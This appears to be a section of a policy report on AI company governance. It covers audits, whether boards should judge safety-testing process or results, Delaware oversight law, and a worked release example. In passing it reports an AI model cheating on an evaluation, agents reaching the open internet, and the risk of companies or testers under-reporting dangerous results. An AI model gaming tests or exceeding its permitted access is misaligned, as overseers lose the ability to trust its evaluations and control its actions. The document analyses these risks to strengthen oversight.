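
How hard it is to recruit auditors depends on what they have to check. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of how the company makes decisions. Auditing a model requires AI safety specialists, who are scarce, and the findings go out of date quickly. Ordinary computing and security skills are mostly enough to audit the surrounding systems. Audits of decision-making rely largely on interviews and documents.

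Detecting several of the failures at AI companies required no rare skill. Someone used to auditing payment systems could have found Anthropic's missing filters and OpenAI's skipped review by making simple comparisons. Judging whether METR should count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure is much harder, and few auditors could do it.

For such questions, Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed, so that the most sensitive records can stay with employees. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance experts in auditing. A company could also recruit from its own safety team, but those recruits would have to wait before checking anything they had helped design. Specialists are so scarce that even a one-year wait would be a real drawback.

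A developer can start internal audit before it has a full team. Monzo, a British online bank, began by outsourcing all of its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with outside auditors, and by 2024 did most of it in-house. Full outsourcing would be riskier for an AI company than for Monzo, because the outside auditors might need to see records that could help someone steal or misuse a model.

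Speed may be a bigger obstacle than recruitment. Companies typically audit their riskiest areas once a year, while major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three releases could pass between audits. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters could have fallen entirely between two annual audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest quicker reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and continuous automated checks. An automated check on the filters could have revealed the gap within a day or two.

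## Should boards judge the results or only the process?

A board can learn from auditors and automated checks whether the safety filters are running and whether staff followed the company's rules. Somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Directors could leave that decision to management and check only how management reached it, or form their own view of the risk.

### The case for staying with process

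Most directors work part-time and cannot rerun a test. But they can check, without any knowledge of virology or hacking, that the company set its pass mark before testing, that the testers did not report to the person in charge of the launch, and that someone wrote down the objections.

Directors are also likely to make worse technical judgments than specialists. Suppose half of a company's models are dangerous. Management judges 90% of models correctly, and a director, judging separately, gets 70% right. When management calls a model safe and the director calls it dangerous, management is right about 79% of the time. A board that always followed its own view in these cases would mostly delay safe models.

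If directors choose the safeguards and the launch date, they are doing management's job, and nobody is left to judge the decision from outside. The chief executive can also avoid responsibility later by pointing out that the board made the choice. Judging managers by results can be unfair too, because luck can make a reckless release harmless or a careful one go badly. Managers who expect blame for bad luck have a reason to hide bad news.

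### The case for looking at results

Staff can follow a good procedure and still measure the wrong thing. METR applied its usual rule in counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure, but did not consider the resulting figure robust. A director who asked only whether the testers had followed their rule would have been told yes, and might not have learned of METR's reservations about the figure.

A board that can stop a release needs grounds for doing so. A broken procedure might be enough to justify a delay, but a dangerous model can pass even when everyone follows the procedure. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have no grounds to stop such a model without some view of what the model might do.

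The director who disagrees with management in the example above is wrong about four times in five. Delay is still the better choice if releasing a dangerous model would do more than about four times as much harm as delaying a safe one. The ratio of those harms could be far higher for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. But the same reasoning would lead a board that feared a large enough catastrophe to block every model, however weak the evidence.

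Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Experts can estimate both, but how much danger a company may impose on the public in return for a given benefit is not a technical question, and they have no special authority on it. When the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve a report that relies on a marginal risk argument, it is hard to see how they could do so responsibly without a view of the risk.

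### What Delaware law asks

Anthropic and OpenAI's corporation are both registered in Delaware, whose law is fairly favorable to directors. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and outside experts. Directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within the competence of the person reporting, and the company must have chosen any outside expert with care. A director who accepts a safety team's account of a test is therefore well protected. It is less clear who is competent to say how likely a new model is to cause a catastrophe.

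In the Caremark case (1996), about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that important information reaches them. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this duty in 2006. Directors breach it if they don't try to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and knowingly fail to monitor it. Allen called such a claim possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

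Plaintiffs have had more success since Marchand v. Barnhill (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received several worrying reports about hygiene, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and its minutes recorded only some favourable information. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations, but the Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because following regulations did not show that the directors had tried to monitor the risk that mattered most to an ice cream company.

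A case from the same year, about the drug developer Clovis Oncology, is closer to AI testing. The company's trial plan allowed it to count a patient's response to its cancer drug only after a second scan confirmed it. Stockholders alleged that management had included unconfirmed responses, reporting a success rate of about 60% when the confirmed rate was closer to 30%, and that directors had seen enough to know this. A Delaware court allowed the claim to proceed. The directors could check the reported rate against the trial plan's counting rule without rerunning the trial or understanding the drug's chemistry.

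No court in these cases held directors liable for misreading difficult evidence. Most large companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, so stockholders have to show bad faith. Courts have also resisted applying the Caremark duty to ordinary business risks. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market.

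### What Boeing's directors were told

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software that relied on a single sensor kept pushing the nose down. Stockholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss their main claim. Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021), in *Boeing*, place the decision in a series of cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after a product safety disaster.

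At that stage the court had to assume that the stockholders' factual claims were true, but the stockholders had taken many of them from Boeing's own board papers. Before the first crash, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. Managers did not have to report on safety at set times, so they decided what directors heard and when, and most of what they sent was favourable or concerned business strategy. Employees had no channel for raising safety concerns with the board. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the court also cited allegations that the board had focused too much on rapid production.

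Boeing's directors did not hold a call about the first crash until more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. When the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the software, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, dismissed the report in a message to the board. The directors treated the crash mainly as a legal and public relations problem. In February 2019 they decided to delay any investigation of their own, and the second aircraft crashed the following month.

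Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn held that the stockholders had adequately alleged that the board had no real system for monitoring safety and that it had ignored the first crash as a warning. The lead director, David Calhoun, had publicly described a faster and more thorough response than the records showed, which suggested to her that the directors knew what they should have been doing. The parties later settled for $237.5 million, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

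The stockholders did not accuse the directors of misunderstanding the software. Their case would have been much weaker if the directors had studied the engineering reports and wrongly concluded that the aircraft was safe.

No Delaware court appears to have applied these decisions to an AI developer. Anthropic and OpenAI already have much of what Boeing lacked, including safety committees and regular briefings. Under Anthropic's current policy, the board also receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches, substantiated or not. Staff can now send these reports to at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which gives them more choice than they had under the 2024 version.

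AI companies may be more exposed to a claim that directors ignored a warning. If OpenAI's committee had learned in June 2026 that agents were reaching the open internet, and had done nothing, its position would have resembled that of Boeing's board after the first crash. No public evidence shows that the committee knew. Even if it did, stockholders might not be able to sue its members, because the committee belongs to a nonprofit, which has no stockholders. An attorney general would probably have to bring the case.

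New laws could also make AI safety harder to treat as an ordinary business risk. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI faces penalties in California if it breaks the safety framework it published to comply with state law. A director who ignores signs of such a breach is ignoring signs that the company may be breaking the law, the kind of failure Delaware courts take most seriously.

### Whether safety tests are like accounts

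Directors on an audit committee oversee a company's accounts without redoing them, and this generally works. But they can rely on several things that a safety committee lacks.

Accountants apply settled standards, so two competent firms should report roughly the same revenue from the same sales. Auditors need licences, and in the United States a public body inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Accounting errors also tend to be discovered. If a company books $10 million of sales to customers who never pay, somebody eventually has to explain the missing money. A company that underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe may see nothing unusual for years.

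The most important difference between financial and safety oversight is that outside auditors have already tested the accounts. They ask banks to confirm balances, watch staff count the stock in warehouses, and match a sample of sales to invoices and payments. They then give an opinion on the accounts and, at larger American listed companies, on the controls that produced them. An audit committee that concentrates on process can therefore rely on an independent judgment of the result, while a safety committee that did the same might have no such judgment.

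Audit committees also examine results. Some figures in a set of accounts are forecasts, such as how much of a bank's lending will never be repaid. American auditors have to discuss the most important estimates with the committee, and a good director asks what would happen if the assumptions behind them were wrong. The risk rating for a new AI model is more like a bank's forecast of bad loans than a count of its cash. The comparison with accounting therefore supports asking about results, at least where no settled standard exists.

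### What research on accountability found

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychological research on how people's judgment changes when they expect to justify it to someone else. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, want accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how people reached their judgment than about what they concluded.

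Managers have usually made up their minds before directors question them at a board briefing, and they may know which answer the directors would like. A committee could do better by telling testers before they start that they will have to explain their choices, and by not revealing which answer it prefers until they have done so.

Later experiments found a more limited benefit from judging the process. Bart de Langhe and colleagues (2011) asked people to make predictions from several clues. Asking them to justify their process, rather than answer for their accuracy, improved their judgment when each clue added to or subtracted from the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Interpreting safety tests is often a task of the second kind, since a low score means much less if the testers made little effort to bring out the model's abilities.

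Welton Chang, Tetlock and others (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Those who had to answer for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who had to answer for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who had to answer for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge. Combining the two gave some of both benefits.

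The forecasters found out fairly soon whether they had been right. A board could likewise judge managers by results when their claims are soon tested in use. But when managers claim that a catastrophe is unlikely, the board has little choice but to examine their reasoning.

The accounting scholar Michael Power was more pessimistic about process checks in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that as audits spread from company finances to hospitals, universities and public services, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself. Organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit. Audits could then become rituals that reassured people but gave them little information, or could push staff towards whatever was easiest to document. An AI safety team might, for example, drop a revealing but messy experiment for one that produces a tidy record.

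Lawsuits can add to this pressure. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises directors to document their oversight in a form that the company can give to stockholders who demand its records. This is sensible advice, since good minutes would help anyone trying to work out what a safety committee knew, but a board can keep detailed minutes of a discussion in which nobody asked a difficult question.

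### What current rules tell reviewers to check

About once a year, Anthropic must commission an outside review of whether it kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A review covering the February 2026 Risk Report could have confirmed that the company followed every step for drafting and approving the report, but the reviewers would have had no reason to ask why the lowest answer available in the staff survey was "below 50%".

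Anthropic has a separate process for outsiders to examine the substance of a Risk Report, but requires it only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund wrote of the February version that Anthropic would effectively be "grading its own homework" until outside review became more common.

OpenAI's arrangements mix the two approaches. Its agreements with the attorneys general give the Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release and the job of overseeing the company's "safety and security processes and practices". Members who read that job description literally could review procedures without ever deciding whether a model was too dangerous, but the delays they have requested suggest that they read it more broadly.

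In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring audits of the largest frontier developers. Neither California nor New York required independent audits at the time, according to law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's comparison of the three states, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that New York had passed a similar requirement, but legislators removed it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence.

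The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Auditors must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks and describe any material deviations. They must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff enough power to carry out the framework. They can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer cannot tie their fee to their findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

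Another law firm, Cooley, sees this as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes are "actually operating as intended" (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). But the developer largely decides what is intended, because it writes the framework that the law requires it to follow, including the thresholds for dangerous abilities. An auditor does not have to judge whether those thresholds are sensible or whether the remaining risk is low enough.

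Auditors may have to go further, because the same section of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. To check compliance, an auditor might have to judge whether a rating of "low" was reasonable, which would require looking at the evidence. It is unclear whether auditors will interpret their task so broadly.

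Auditing companies against their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a governance framework to comply with California law and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain describes it as a watered-down version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI commits in the Preparedness Framework to working with outsiders on evaluations and safeguard tests, but in the newer document it writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input". If OpenAI used that wording in Illinois and then consulted nobody, an auditor might find no deviation to report. Anthropic also has a separate document for its legal duties, as Williams and Freund note, so a state auditor may never check whether the company followed its Responsible Scaling Policy.

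Even so, these audits could catch real failures, such as the release of GPT-4 in India before its safety review. OpenAI also promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not changed the document in 17 months. It may have reviewed the document and decided to change nothing, and an auditor could ask for evidence of that review.

Directors will need to ask for the results, because the law's audit provisions do not require anyone to give the board the full audit report. The company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The law also requires a quarterly summary of anonymous staff reports for officers and directors, so directors will hear about some staff concerns directly, through a channel that Boeing's board did not have.

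### Setting the rules before the results arrive

Directors can largely avoid choosing between process and results by making their most important decisions before testing starts. They decide how much risk to accept, which results would stop a release, and what management must do if a test is inconclusive. They appoint someone to argue against management's conclusion. When the results come in, they ask whether the tests would have exposed a dangerous model.

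Directors can ask whether most models that are dangerous would also get a low score on the test. That question is about results, but directors can answer it without estimating the danger themselves. If most would, a low score means little, however carefully the testers followed the plan.

Anthropic's directors can already set rules in advance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's policy, and the board must approve them in consultation with the trust. But Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Some of the changes were useful clarifications, and a board should not keep a bad rule just because it is old. It could still insist that management judge each model by the rules in force when testing began.

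Strict rules can also discourage companies from reporting results honestly. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, crossing a threshold could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic said it rewrote the policy partly because these consequences gave it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold. A board that adopts a strict rule therefore needs someone other than management to decide whether a model has met it.

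Directors without technical knowledge might also write bad rules, but they would have time to consult experts and no launch planned for the following week. If a rule later seems wrong, they can change it openly and record why. That is safer than leaving management to explain, after a disappointing test, why the rule should not apply.

### One release, judged three ways

A hypothetical company's rules require stronger safeguards for any model that breaks into a simulated office network in at least 10% of attempts. Testers plan 20 attempts, each with a two-hour limit, and an internal auditor confirms that they followed the plan exactly. The model succeeds once, a rate of 5%, and management recommends release. An appendix shows that nine of the 19 failed attempts ran out of time while the model was still making progress.

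A board that judges only the process would probably approve the release. The time limit was in the plan, nobody hid the appendix and the right people signed. The directors might ask why the testers chose a two-hour limit, but they would accept any reasonable answer.

A board that judges results would probably focus on the nine unfinished attempts. If two of them had succeeded with more time, the rate would have been 15%, well over the limit. The directors might conclude that the model was dangerous and delay it, and they could be right. But they would be guessing about hacking, and a less cautious board might make the opposite guess from the same appendix. If the testers expected every unresolved result to cause a delay, they might also leave the next one out.

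A board that sets rules in advance might have required stronger safeguards unless the test had at least a 95% chance of catching a model that succeeds 20% of the time, twice the limit. Even if time limits made no difference, such a model would have about a 7% chance of succeeding no more than once in 20 attempts, so the test would catch it only about 93% of the time. With 40 attempts and a maximum of three successes, that would rise to about 97%. Management could run the larger test, or add the safeguards and launch.

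These directors have to decide that a model at twice the limit is worth catching and that 95% certainty is enough, but not whether the model is dangerous. Both decisions are judgments about how much risk to accept, and directors are as well placed to make them as anyone in the company. However, their rule does not cover time limits. The person they had asked to argue against release would probably bring up the nine unfinished attempts, and the directors would have to decide what to do about them without a rule.

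Under Delaware law, a claim like the one against Boeing's directors would probably fail against all three boards, because each had a system for hearing about the risk and paid attention to what it heard.
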